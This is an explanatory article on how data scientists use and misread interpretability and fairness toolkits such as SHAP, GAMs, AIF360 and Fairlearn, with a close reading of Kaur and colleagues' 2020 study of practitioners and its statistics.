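# How Practitioners Use and Misuse Machine-Learning Interpretability and Fairness Toolkits

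## What do these toolkits do, and how are their users studied?

Machine-learning interpretability tools and fairness toolkits are software libraries for inspecting predictive models. An interpretability tool shows how a model's inputs relate to its outputs. A fairness toolkit combines fairness metrics with algorithms for bias mitigation. The metrics compare a model's outcomes or errors between groups of people, and the algorithms change the data, the training or the outputs to improve a metric. The users are practitioners, meaning people whose job is to build, test or maintain machine-learning systems, such as data scientists and machine-learning engineers.

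Studies of these users came later than the software. When Kaur, Nori and colleagues published *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), a study of data scientists using two interpretability tools, the number of techniques was growing, but there had been little evaluation of whether they helped anyone. Judging whether a practitioner has read a plot or a metric correctly requires knowing what the number means, which is less obvious than the plots make it look.

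Most of the models in this research work on tables. Each row describes one person, each column is a feature such as age or education, and the model computes a score from each row. A common example is the Adult Income dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census. Models trained on it estimate the probability that a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

### Glassbox models and post-hoc explanations

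Practitioners can make such a model readable in two ways. One is to choose a glassbox model, which is simple enough for software to display its workings directly. An example is a points system that adds three points for one answer and subtracts two for another. The other is to train a more complex model, such as a neural network or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees, and run a second program that computes a post-hoc explanation of its predictions. The graph of a glassbox model shows the model itself, whereas a post-hoc explanation is a summary that may differ from what the model computes. Kaur and colleagues note that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued against post-hoc explanations for this reason when the stakes are high.

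The glassbox model that recurs in this literature is the generalized additive model, or GAM. It has one curve per feature. To make a prediction, the software looks up the height of each curve at a person's values and adds the heights together. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, give the general form, which written out is

$$g(y)=f_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_D(x_D)$$

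Here *x*₁ to *x*_D are the person's feature values, each *f* with a feature beside it is a curve that training produces, *f*₀ is a constant, and *g* is a link function that puts the prediction *y* on a scale suited to addition. The curves can bend and jump, unlike the straight lines of ordinary linear regression, but no curve depends on a second feature. (Some versions add terms for pairs of features, which the software draws as heatmaps.)

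The restriction reduces accuracy less than one might expect. InterpretML, the GAM package that Kaur and colleagues tested, fits its curves with boosted decision trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. On their version of the census-income data, the GAM reached an accuracy of .907, and a boosted-tree model that could combine features reached .904.

Among post-hoc methods, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around it. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) also starts from single predictions, but users can combine its results over a whole dataset. Its developers still maintain it and released version 0.52.0 on 28 May 2026, according to SHAP's *Release notes*.

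### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP divides a single prediction among the model's features, using a rule from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something together might share it. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. A feature's SHAP value is its share of that prediction.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, set out the formula. Write *N* for the set of all *n* features, and *v*(*S*) for the model's score when one knows only the features in the subset *S*. The share of feature *i* is

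$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The difference in the last parentheses is the change in the score from adding feature *i* to the features in *S*. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The formula therefore gives the average change in the score from adding feature *i*, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

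Suppose a model scores loan applicants on age and education. With neither feature known, the score is 0.2, the average over all applicants. For one applicant, knowing only age raises the score to 0.4, knowing only education raises it to 0.5, and knowing both raises it to 0.8. The two features can be added in either order.

| Order | Age adds | Education adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
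| Education first | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Mean (the SHAP value) | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The starting score and the two shares add up to the prediction (0.2 + 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.8), and the formula guarantees this for every prediction. On their own, the features raise the score by 0.2 and 0.3, a total of 0.5, but together they raise it by 0.6. The extra 0.1 comes from the combination, and the formula splits it evenly between the two features. Someone who sees only 0.25 and 0.35 cannot tell that the combination mattered.

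Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, prove that SHAP values obscure such interactions in general. They also derive a check in which a practitioner trains a GAM on the same data. If the GAM easily matches the complex model's accuracy, SHAP values are generally trustworthy for that dataset, but if it cannot, the practitioner should be wary of them.

Making a prediction "with neither feature known" raises a further difficulty, because a trained model needs a value in every column. The software has to fill the gaps with values from other records and average the results. Kumar and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing so. A conditional method draws the missing values from people who resemble the applicant in the known features. It can credit a feature that has no effect on the model's output because that feature correlates with one that does. An interventional method draws the values without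 regard to the known features, so it feeds the model improbable records, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience. The model has learned little about such cases, yet its behaviour on them affects the explanation. Slack and colleagues, whose work Kumar and colleagues describe, exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real records but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanation looked fair.

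Users can change SHAP's method without noticing. According to its documentation, the default for tree models is the interventional method if the user supplies a background dataset. Otherwise, the software uses counts of the training records that went down each branch of the trees.

Most users encounter SHAP values as plots. A bar chart ranks features by the average size of their SHAP values, ignoring sign. A summary plot draws a dot for each person and feature, and a dependence plot shows one feature's values against its SHAP values. The bar chart loses the most information because it reduces each feature to a single average. In SHAP's worked example *Census income classification with XGBoost*, capital gains change a few predictions a lot while age changes all of them a little, and the bar chart can't show that difference.

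These plots often use log-odds instead of probabilities. SHAP explains log-odds by default for classifiers from XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular boosted-tree libraries. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 10% has −2.2. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a prediction of 50% to 73%, but a prediction of 90% only to 96%. To get a probability, the user must convert the total log-odds, not the individual SHAP values. For random forests from the scikit-learn library, SHAP explains probabilities instead, so two plots that look alike may use different units.

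This confusion dates back to at least 2018, when a user named asstergi asked on the project's GitHub page why the output for a yes-or-no task fell outside the range from zero to one, and learned from the reply that the numbers were log-odds. GAM curves for yes-or-no outcomes use the same scale, because the link function *g* is then the log-odds.

### What SHAP values and GAM curves leave out

SHAP values describe a model that has learned correlations, so they don't necessarily show what causes an outcome. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's documentation, demonstrates this with a simulated subscription business in which the true causes of renewal are known. They trained a model to predict which customers would renew. Customers who reported more bugs received higher SHAP values for that feature,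 as if bug reports promoted renewal. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering one made renewal less likely. The pattern arose because customers who needed the product used it more, encountered and reported more bugs, and also renewed. This does no harm to a revenue forecast, but it would mislead a manager who used the plot to decide how to increase renewals.

A SHAP value does not even reliably show whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the score. Kumar and colleagues construct a model with one feature, *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with *x* = 1 gets the maximum score of 2, so any change in *x* lowers the score. But because the average score is 0, *x* has a SHAP value of +2, which could be misread as a reason to increase *x*.

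They also show that duplicating information changes how much credit each column gets. If the loan example gains a third column, years of schooling, that always matches the education column, their derivation under a conditional method gives age 0.27 and each of the two schooling columns 0.17. The prediction is still 0.8, but education's credit, previously 0.35, is now split between two columns that total 0.33, so age ranks first among the columns. If the duplicate were a proxy for a protected characteristic, two fairness audits of what is effectively the same model would produce different numbers.

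SHAP values do not identify faults in the data. Kumar and colleagues list questions that data scientists might want answered, including whether an error occurred while a feature was being processed. They conclude that SHAP may inform an investigation but does not answer such questions directly. If a processing step has replaced missing ages with the average age, SHAP will show how the model uses the corrupted column. At best, the plot will have an odd shape that a person must notice and investigate.

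The way software fits a GAM's curves can affect whether they show an odd shape that a user could notice. Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of GAM on intensive-care records in which a measure of blood oxygen was usually missing for the healthier patients. Someone had filled the gaps with the mean, 332. A GAM built from boosted trees showed a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly 332, an obvious clue to the filled-in values. A GAM built from splines, which are smooth curves, could not represent the drop and gave a distorted curve between 300 and 600.

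Their more troubling example concerns COMPAS, a dataset about defendants in Broward County, Florida, and whether they reoffended. Of three GAMs with similar accuracy, one showed no effect of race and another showed a strong one. This can happen when race correlates with other features, because a training algorithm can put the effect on the race curve or spread it over the other curves with little change in the predictions. Algorithms that prefer few features tend to flatten the race curve, so the model looks unbiased even though the bias remains in its other curves.

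Algorithms that favour few features can also predict worse for small groups. On the Adult Income data, the boosted-tree GAM that favoured few features had 5% more prediction error overall than the standard version, but 19% more for the 271 people whose race the dataset records as "Other". Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs that spread weight over many features, because these make bias more likely to be visible. They concede, though, that there is no easy way to judge which curve is closer to the causal truth.

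### Fairness metrics and mitigation

Calculating a fairness metric requires only the model's decisions, each person's group and, for some metrics, the correct answers. For example, a model might select people for a job interview from two groups of 100.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Selected | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified | 50 | 25 |
| Qualified and selected | 45 | 20 |

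The selection-rate difference subtracts one group's selection rate from the other's, which gives 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. The disparate-impact ratio divides the disadvantaged group's rate by the other group's, giving 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50, where 1 would mean equal rates. Equal opportunity requires that qualified people have the same chance of selection in both groups. The model selects 45 of 50 qualified people in group A (0.90) and 20 of 25 in group B (0.80), a gap of 0.10.

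Members of group B are half as likely to be selected as members of group A, according to the disparate-impact ratio, while the groups are fairly close on equal opportunity. Both figures are correct, and they differ mostly because the share of qualified people is twice as high in group A. A perfect model, which selected every qualified person and nobody else, would have an equal-opportunity gap of zero and still have a disparate-impact ratio of 0.50. Improving one metric can also worsen the other. If the employer cut group A's selections to 30 to equalize the selection rates, at most 30 of that group's 50 qualified members could be selected, a rate of 0.60, compared with 0.80 for qualified members of group B.

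Which metric to use depends on the purpose of the decision and on whether the label "qualified" can be trusted, so calculation alone can't settle the choice. In a real dataset, the label is based on some recorded outcome, perhaps the ratings of earlier managers. If those managers underrated group B, equal opportunity is calculated from their biased ratings, while the selection rates don't depend on them.

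Once a metric shows a gap, the practitioner can intervene at three points:

- **Before training**, by changing the data. One Fairlearn method applies linear transformations that remove the correlation between a sensitive feature, such as sex, and the other columns.
- **During training**, by changing what the algorithm optimizes. In adversarial debiasing, a second neural network tries to infer the sensitive feature while the classifier learns to prevent it. A reduction method wraps around an ordinary training algorithm and reruns it, each time with different weights on the records, until the gap is small enough.
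- **After training**, by changing the outputs. The practitioner leaves the model alone and adjusts how its scores become decisions, for instance with a lower cut-off for group B. The software then needs to know each person's group.

### What AIF360 and Fairlearn contain

Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) introduced IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) in a paper titled *AI Fairness 360*. Their aims included deepening understanding of fairness metrics and bias mitigation, giving researchers and industry a common platform to share and compare algorithms, and moving research algorithms into industrial use. A platform for comparing algorithms should include as many as possible, but a practitioner checking a single model then has to find the right algorithm among them.

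The library covers all three points of intervention. According to its installation instructions, which the OECD's *AI Fairness 360* catalogue entry reproduces, all the metrics work immediately after installation, but some algorithms need additional packages. These optional packages support two methods that transform the training data (optimized preprocessing and learned fair representations), a "disparate impact remover" that edits feature values, adversarial debiasing, and reductions. The list of optional packages also includes LIME.

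Published counts of AI Fairness 360's metrics and mitigation algorithms reflect the toolkit at the time of writing and differ slightly. Tejada (2020), in *The AI Fairness 360 toolkit is becoming even more accessible*, reported over 70 metrics and 11 algorithms. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), who watched practitioners try both toolkits for the first time in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, reported over 71 metrics and 9 algorithms. They add that IBM itself recommends AI Fairness 360 only for allocation or risk assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes.

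Fairlearn began at Microsoft Research and is now a community project. It focuses on allocation harms, where a system withholds an opportunity or resource from some people, and quality-of-service harms, where it works less well for some people than for others. The documentation of Fairlearn 0.13.0 lists modules for metrics, preprocessing, reductions, adversarial training, postprocessing and example datasets, and an experimental module. The reduction methods accept several fairness definitions as targets, including equal selection rates (called demographic parity in Fairlearn) and equal opportunity (called true positive rate parity).

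Fairlearn's developers acknowledge the limits of their code. In the user-guide page *Mitigations*, they explain that the algorithms come with mathematical guarantees about how close a metric will get to zero, but warn that "this does not mean that the results are fair". In *Frequently asked questions*, they write that they have no automated tool for choosing a mitigation algorithm and no concrete plans for detecting bias in datasets. They add that it may be better to intervene during data gathering, or through monitoring after deployment, than during training. Practitioners therefore still have to choose the groups, metric and remedy themselves.

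### How researchers study the users

Practitioners misuse a tool when they rely on it too heavily, for example by approving a model because its SHAP plot looks sensible. Misuse often occurs with over-trust, which is more confidence in a tool or model than its output warrants. The opposite error is disuse, which is abandoning or neglecting a tool, perhaps one that would have exposed a problem.

A wrong mental model can cause either. A mental model is what a user believes a tool does, which may differ from what its designer intended. For example, a practitioner has a wrong one if they think that a SHAP value of 0.35 for education means more schooling would raise the score. But behaviour alone does not reveal a mental model, because someone may understand a metric and still skip it to meet a deadline.

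Researchers learn about deadlines mainly from interviews, which can cover events that could not be staged in a laboratory, such as a dispute with a manager over whether to launch. But interviews rely on memory and candour, and people cannot report misreading a plot if they don't know they did.

To catch such errors, researchers have to watch practitioners work. In a contextual inquiry, they observe practitioners doing a realistic task and question them as they go. If the researchers have planted faults in the data beforehand, they know what a correct reading would find. In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking while they use the tool, which reveals when a label confuses them or they make a wrong assumption, though the constant talking may change how they work. In both kinds of study, participants usually work on someone else's data, with an observer present and nothing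 at stake, so they may be more or less careful than they would be in their jobs.

The samples are also small. Kaur and colleagues observed eleven people, and so did Deng and colleagues. A few sessions can show that a misunderstanding occurs and how it unfolds, but not how common it is. Even with participants drawn at random, an error that one in ten practitioners makes would not appear in about 31% of eleven-person studies.

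Researchers get quantitative data from surveys. Kaur and colleagues followed six interviews and eleven observed sessions with a survey of 197 data scientists. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, but few surveys in this field use random samples. Researchers tend to recruit through their own contacts and online groups, and the people who respond are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues are. Many respondents also quit partway through. In the survey by Deng and colleagues, 71 people started and 21 finished. Asking people whether they understand a tool measures their confidence, so the more informative surveys also have respondents interpret a plot, and researchers score their answers.

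None of these methods can show that a tool improves or worsens anyone's work, because they lack a comparison with similar people who did without it. In a controlled experiment, researchers make that comparison by randomly assigning participants to different conditions, such as with and without an explanation, and measuring how many find the fault. With enough participants, a difference between the groups is evidence that the explanation had an effect. However, the task is short and artificial, and the participants are often not practitioners, since professionals are expensive and hard to recruit. The result also holds only for the comparison the researchers chose, so an explanation that works better than no explanation might still work worse than spending ten minutes looking through the raw data.

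## Can data scientists read the output of SHAP and interpretable models?

Kaur and colleagues studied this question through interviews, observation and a survey, using material from each stage in the next. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company, for about 40 minutes each, about what goes wrong when they build and evaluate models. They identified six common problems, five of which concerned the data: badly handled missing values, changes over time, duplicate categories, features that repeat each other, and arbitrary groupings. The sixth was the difficulty of working out how to improve a model from a small number of its errors. The researchers acknowledge that six interviews cannot produce a complete list, but the problems came from people's daily work.

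For the contextual inquiry, the researchers built these problems into the Adult Income data or into the questions they asked about it. They recruited eleven data scientists through the internal mailing list of a large technology company. Each received a Jupyter notebook (a document that combines code, output and text) containing the data, a trained model, plots from one interpretability tool and a set of questions. Six, chosen at random, worked with the GAM from InterpretML, and the other five worked with SHAP explanations of a boosted-tree model from LightGBM. All eleven also received a printed tutorial on their tool's plots and the mathematics behind them.

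Both tools produced three kinds of plot. A global explanation ranks features by importance over the whole dataset. A single-feature plot (a curve in the GAM, a dependence plot in SHAP) shows how the score varies with one feature, such as age. A local explanation breaks down the prediction for one person.

On average, the participants had spent two years in their current role and rated their familiarity with GAMs or SHAP at 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Most did not know the dataset well. They explored the notebook freely and then answered ten questions, four about what the plots showed and six that each targeted one of the problems. For example, they were asked about the relationship between age and income without being told that anything might be wrong with the ages.

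### Six problems, eleven data scientists

The scoring was lenient. Participants received credit for uncovering a problem if their answer mentioned any confusion, suspicion or need for more testing.

| Problem | How the researchers introduced it | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Set age to 38, the average, for 10% of the people earning over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Changes over time | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work on current data, after adjusting for inflation | 10 of 11 |
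| Duplicate categories | Split one type of employer into "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included two columns with the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groupings | Grouped weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Too few errors to learn from | Asked how to improve the model, given local explanations for 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

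Kaur and colleagues report that each participant identified 2.5 problems on average. (The counts in the table add up to 29, or 2.6 each.) That average makes the participants look better at reading plots than they were, because the two problems that most people noticed did not require them to spot anything odd in a plot. For one, participants were asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work, which practically gave the problem away. For the other, the question about the 20 errors, they were asked to do something that could not be done effectively, and they could recognize this by trying.

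The other four problems were in the data, and participants had to infer them from the plots or their own exploration. The 11 participants noticed an average of one of these problems each, or 11 of a possible 44.

Some of the clues were subtle. In a plot of employer types, three federal categories look legitimate unless someone reads the names and asks how a federal employee differs from a federal worker. The working-hours groups put a person who works 31 hours a week together with one who works 59, so the plot cannot show any difference between them. To notice this, a participant has to question the group boundaries. The importance of education is split between two columns, as it was with the duplicated schooling columns in the loan example.

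Participants were nevertheless confident. On a scale from 1 to 7, their confidence averaged 5.6 that they understood the plots and 5.0 that the explanations were reasonable. Average confidence fell below 5 only on the question about improving the model from 20 errors, which was visibly too hard. It stayed high on the questions where most of them missed a fault.

### The spike at age 38

The missing-values problem is the easiest to follow in numbers. Suppose that 250 people in a dataset really are 38 years old and that 75 of them, or 30%, earn more than $50,000. Someone then finds 250 high earners of other ages whose ages are missing and fills in 38 for all of them. The group recorded as 38 now contains 500 people, and its share of high earners is

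$$\frac{75+250}{250+250}=\frac{325}{500}=65\%$$

The shares at 37 and 39 hardly change, so a plot of income against age has a spike one year wide. On the log-odds scale, 30% is −0.85 and 65% is 0.62, so in a model that used only age, the curve would jump by about 1.5 at 38 and drop back at 39.

The model has learned the data correctly, and the plot accurately shows what it learned. The harm comes when the model scores new people whose ages are known. It would give a person who really is 38 a score of 65%, although only 30% of such people are high earners. The blood-oxygen values in the intensive-care records had the same kind of fault.

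A reader can doubt this pattern without knowing statistics, because there is no obvious reason for people to earn much more at 38 than at 37 or 39. Four of the eleven participants raised some doubt. Another, who was using the GAM, observed that age 38 seemed to have the highest positive influence on income and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This participant read the plot correctly, since age 38 did raise the model's score the most, but was wrong to accept the pattern as a fact about income without asking where it came from.

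One participant using SHAP ran several tests on the data, concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!", and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But the tests used the same altered ages as the model, so their agreement with SHAP was no evidence that the ages were right. Counting the people of each age would have been more useful. In the invented example, this would show 500 people recorded as 38 and perhaps about 250 at each neighbouring age.

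Kaur and colleagues classify this behaviour as misuse, and they found that most participants relied too heavily on the tools. Two participants were more sceptical. One, using the GAM, complained that the tool only drew pictures and offered no interpretation. The other, using SHAP, realized that they did not fully understand how the software calculated its scores, wanted to recheck all their answers, and eventually doubted that the tool told them much they could not have worked out alone. The researchers count this as disuse. The participant may have missed some useful information, but the doubt was reasonable, given how easily SHAP values can mislead.

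The same participant noticed that the axes of different plots covered different ranges. Many others did not, and they misjudged how much each feature contributed to individual predictions. The participant was also frustrated by SHAP's force plot, a single bar in which coloured segments represent the features that push a prediction up or down. Readers have to compare the segments by length, and the participant asked whether this required "some sort of calipers".

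Several participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One admitted they did not fully understand what SHAP values were but reasoned that a popular tool must show them for a reason. Another thought that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Most people judge software this way, and it usually works because widely used libraries are less likely to contain serious coding errors. But popularity does not help with the age column, because the library was working properly and the fault was in the data. A third participant trusted the GAM more because its plots were new to them and seemed very transparent.

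### What respondents thought the scores meant

Kaur and colleagues then used the survey to find out how common these misunderstandings were. They advertised it on social media and on internal mailing lists at a large technology company, and accepted people who rated their machine-learning experience at least 3 out of 7. They received 253 responses and discarded those with gibberish or identical text in every open field, which left 197.

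Respondents saw the same data, models and tools as the participants in the contextual inquiry, but they could not run any code. Instead, the survey showed them plots and the results of commands that the earlier participants had often used. Respondents answered four blocks of questions, about global feature importance, the effect of age, one correct prediction and one wrong prediction. Each block included an open question, ratings of the respondent's confidence and a multiple-choice question with a known answer, such as which feature was the third most important. The survey took about 44 minutes on average.

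A person can find the third most important feature in a chart by counting down the bars, without knowing what their length measures. The researchers therefore also asked respondents to describe the axes. The score axis was labelled "Score" in the GAM plots and "Shap value" in the SHAP plots. Three researchers discussed the answers until they agreed on how to classify them.

| Description of the score axis | Local explanation | Single-feature plot | Global explanation |
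|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Correct but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

People in the last row often mistook the score for the model's prediction or for the correct answer for the person in question. Someone who reads a SHAP value of 0.6 as a prediction would think the model gives a 60% chance of a high income. On the log-odds scale, that value would actually raise a prediction of 50% to about 65%, before the other features' contributions are added.

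The row for repeated titles is harder to interpret. A respondent who typed "Shap value" may not have known what it meant, or may not have wanted to write a definition near the end of a long survey. More people may therefore have understood the plots than the table shows. But lack of effort alone can't explain the wrong answers, which make up about half of the total for every plot.

The number of people behind these percentages is also unclear. The 1.9% figure cannot be a share of all 197 people, because three people would be 1.5% and four would be 2.0%. The researchers must have calculated the percentages from a smaller group, whose size they do not report. The percentages are therefore less precise than they look, though a modest correction would not make 2% or 6% a large share.

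Although respondents understood the plots poorly, some expected too much of them. When Kaur and colleagues asked respondents how they would use the plots in their own work, some gave realistic answers, such as finding the most important features or seeing how the model made a prediction. Others named uses that no interpretability tool could support, including automatic checks for societal bias in a dataset or for unfair outcomes.

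### Why the GAM plots were easier

Each respondent saw only one tool, chosen at random, so the survey was also an experiment. Before analysing the data, the researchers preregistered the eight outcomes they would measure and the comparisons they would make. Respondents who saw GAM plots answered the multiple-choice questions more accurately than those who saw SHAP plots. They were also more confident that they understood the plots and reported less mental effort on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire.

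Kaur and colleagues conclude that explanations based on GAMs are easier to understand than those based on SHAP. But the two tools described different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanation method. The researchers would have preferred to use SHAP on the GAM, but this took too much computing power, so they used it on a LightGBM model that had almost the same accuracy on the census data.

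Two equally accurate models can differ in complexity. A GAM keeps its features separate, so its plot for age is a single line. A LightGBM model can combine age with other features, so two people of the same age can have different SHAP values for age, and the plot is a cloud of dots. Some of SHAP's disadvantage may therefore come from the complexity of the model it had to explain. Some may also come from the design of the plots, and drawing the same SHAP values better might help. The result is best read as a comparison of two packages as practitioners would use them, with their standard plots and tutorials.

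The researchers were also not neutral about the packages. Three of the six authors, Harsha Nori, Samuel Jenkins and Rich Caruana, had presented InterpretML in a paper the year before. According to Microsoft's publication page for Kaur and colleagues' paper, Microsoft Research developed the algorithm in InterpretML, the Explainable Boosting Machine. Preregistration prevented the researchers from choosing the most favourable outcomes afterwards, but a preference could still have influenced earlier decisions, such as which plots to show and how to word the tutorials.

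Chance is a less plausible explanation, even though the researchers did not adjust their tests for the number of comparisons. They justified this by noting that they made only four pairwise comparisons per outcome. But there were eight outcomes, and they also tested normal against manipulated plots on each, which makes 40 tests in total. If none of the differences were real, 40 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce two significant results on average. However, the GAM's advantage appeared on all three outcomes with both the ordinary and the manipulated plots, in different groups of people. Random error would rarely produce a pattern this consistent.

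### Plots with the wrong feature names

The researchers used the manipulated set to test whether respondents would object to explanations that made no sense. They rearranged the feature names in the global and local explanations so that the features with the smallest contributions appeared most important and vice versa. They randomly assigned respondents to one of four conditions.

| | Normal plots | Manipulated plots |
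|---|---|---|
| GAM | 49 people | 51 people |
| SHAP | 51 people | 46 people |

The wrong names lowered one of the ratings. Respondents who saw the manipulated plots were less confident that the underlying model was reasonable, with both the GAM and SHAP, which suggests that they did not trust the tools merely because there were plots. Confidence was lower with the manipulated GAM plots than with the manipulated SHAP plots, which suggests that the GAM made the nonsense easier to notice. Kaur and colleagues describe the overall effect as reassuring. It remains significant after a correction for 40 tests, although the reported test statistic, *F*(1, 101), seems to come from a smaller sample. With all 197 respondents, the second number would be about 193.

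Confidence in the explanations themselves did not differ detectably between the conditions. This may have been a sensible reaction, because the respondents could not have known that someone had rearranged the names. Anyone who took a strange plot to be an accurate account of a strange model would lose confidence in the model but not in the explanation.

Respondents' judgments of whether the model was ready for deployment are harder to defend. Their ratings did not differ detectably between the normal and manipulated conditions. Few respondents expressed suspicions in any condition, and that number did not differ detectably either. Across all four conditions, 18.3% rated the model's readiness low, 14.2% were neutral, and the remaining two thirds thought it was more or less ready.

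The manipulation may have affected willingness to deploy even though the study detected no difference. With about 50 people in each condition, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.56 standard deviations. Combining the tools to compare all normal plots with all manipulated ones lowers the detectable difference to about 0.4 standard deviations. A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed. But the manipulated plots were supposed to be nonsense, so careful readers should have shown more than a small drop in willingness to deploy.

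The open answers suggest why so many approved. Most people who gave high ratings relied on intuition from earlier projects. One thought the performance figures looked good and would have deployed the model to see if it worked. Some said they would persuade a customer by asking the customer to trust their judgement.

Others made up explanations to fit the plot. One respondent, who saw manipulated SHAP plots, found it sensible that a white, college-educated, married person with a full-time private-sector job would have a high income. Another, who saw normal SHAP plots, thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they were more likely to inherit. Such an explanation doesn't test the model, because the loss of a partner's earnings would have explained a prediction of lower incomes just as well.

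The second respondent also thought the model did not seem much affected by ethnicity or gender bias. As the COMPAS example showed, a small effect for a protected feature does not rule out bias.

Respondents with low ratings tended to use the plots to look for problems. One asked what was happening with the 37- and 38-year-olds. Another noticed that marital status was the strongest predictor and asked whether a lender should approve loans for married people and refuse single ones. A third would not consider deploying the model without confidence intervals and a test score. When the researchers asked how they would present the model to a customer, these respondents tended to argue against using it.

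The deployment question was hypothetical, and the survey didn't specify a use for the income predictions, so "ready for deployment" is hard to judge. A person might approve a model for a trial but not for deciding on loans.

### Did confident people read the plots worse?

In their survey, Kaur and colleagues found that people who felt they understood the plots generally did read them better, with a correlation of 0.49 between confidence and accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Over-trust therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the most confident people would then often have been the ones who misread the plots. But accuracy accounted for about a quarter of the variation in confidence (0.49² ≈ 0.24), so plenty of people must still have been confident and wrong, or unsure and right.

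This is consistent with the high confidence participants showed in the contextual inquiry, because the two studies measured different skills. The multiple-choice questions asked what a plot showed, while the planted problems required people to question the data behind it. Someone can be justifiably confident that they have found the highest point on a curve without asking why it is there.

Respondents also read the plots more accurately if they had used machine learning for longer or if it was a larger part of their daily work. Both factors predicted accuracy in a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Familiarity with interpretability tools and time in their current role did not significantly predict accuracy.

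In a second regression, respondents who read the plots more accurately gave somewhat lower deployment ratings, as did those with more machine-learning experience. Those who thought the explanations and the model were reasonable gave higher ratings. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a study of six kinds of explanation plot, two of them from SHAP, also reports in its subtitle an inverse relationship between comprehension and trust.

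The coefficient for accuracy was −0.01. If the researchers scored accuracy out of 100, as seems likely from the size of the numbers, a person who got all four multiple-choice questions right would rate the model about one point lower on the seven-point scale than a person who got none right. That is a real difference in caution, but it would not turn most approvals into refusals.

Kaur and colleagues overstate two related results. They describe experience as strongly negatively correlated with confidence that the explanations were reasonable (*r* = −0.17) and that the model was reasonable (*r* = −0.27). By the usual conventions, these correlations are weak. Experience accounts for about 3% of the variation in the first rating and 7% in the second. The researchers may have meant that the correlations were statistically significant, but with a sample of 197, even a weak correlation can be.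 They also report a p-value below 0.01 for the smaller correlation, while the standard two-sided calculation gives about 0.02.

These analyses were also exploratory and not preregistered, and experience was not randomly assigned. Experienced people might be more cautious because they have seen models fail, or naturally cautious people might stay in the field longer.

Some respondents did not follow the pattern. One with only two months of experience worried about the spike between 35 and 39 because it seemed to describe a very specific group of people. Another, with four years of experience, saw nothing suspicious in the manipulated GAM plots. The researchers think the difference came from the respondents' mental models. People who knew roughly what the plots represented evaluated them carefully, while some experienced people without that knowledge relied on intuition.

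A later study gives further reason to doubt that experience reliably improves plot reading. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, gave SHAP plots to 12 experts and 11 novices. The novices answered slightly more questions correctly (80.9% against 74.2%), but the groups were so small that the gap could easily be chance.

### Would other data scientists do the same?

All participants in the contextual inquiry came from one company, and an unreported share of the survey respondents came from company mailing lists. Colleagues may share training, software and habits, so their mistakes may be less typical of the profession than the sample size suggests. The researchers also used a single tabular dataset, on a subject everyone has opinions about. People can easily invent a reason why married people earn more, but they might find it harder to invent one for readings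 from a factory sensor.

The survey also put respondents at a disadvantage by showing them static plots. Someone who wondered about the spike at 38 could not count the people of each age or remove the suspicious records and retrain the model. Participants in the contextual inquiry could run such checks, but they had only about the length of a meeting to learn a new dataset and a tool they knew moderately well. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that neither setting may have been realistic enough and that a longer study might have found different behaviour.

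Every participant had an interpretability tool. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, later added a comparison with people who had none.

In a master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) partially replicated the contextual inquiry with ten data scientists at the Dutch bank ING. The replication gives some idea of how much the results depend on the setting. He replaced the census records with data about people who had applied for credit secured on their homes, and the model predicted who would repay. As in the original study, half the participants used a GAM and half used SHAP. They thought aloud while working over video call.

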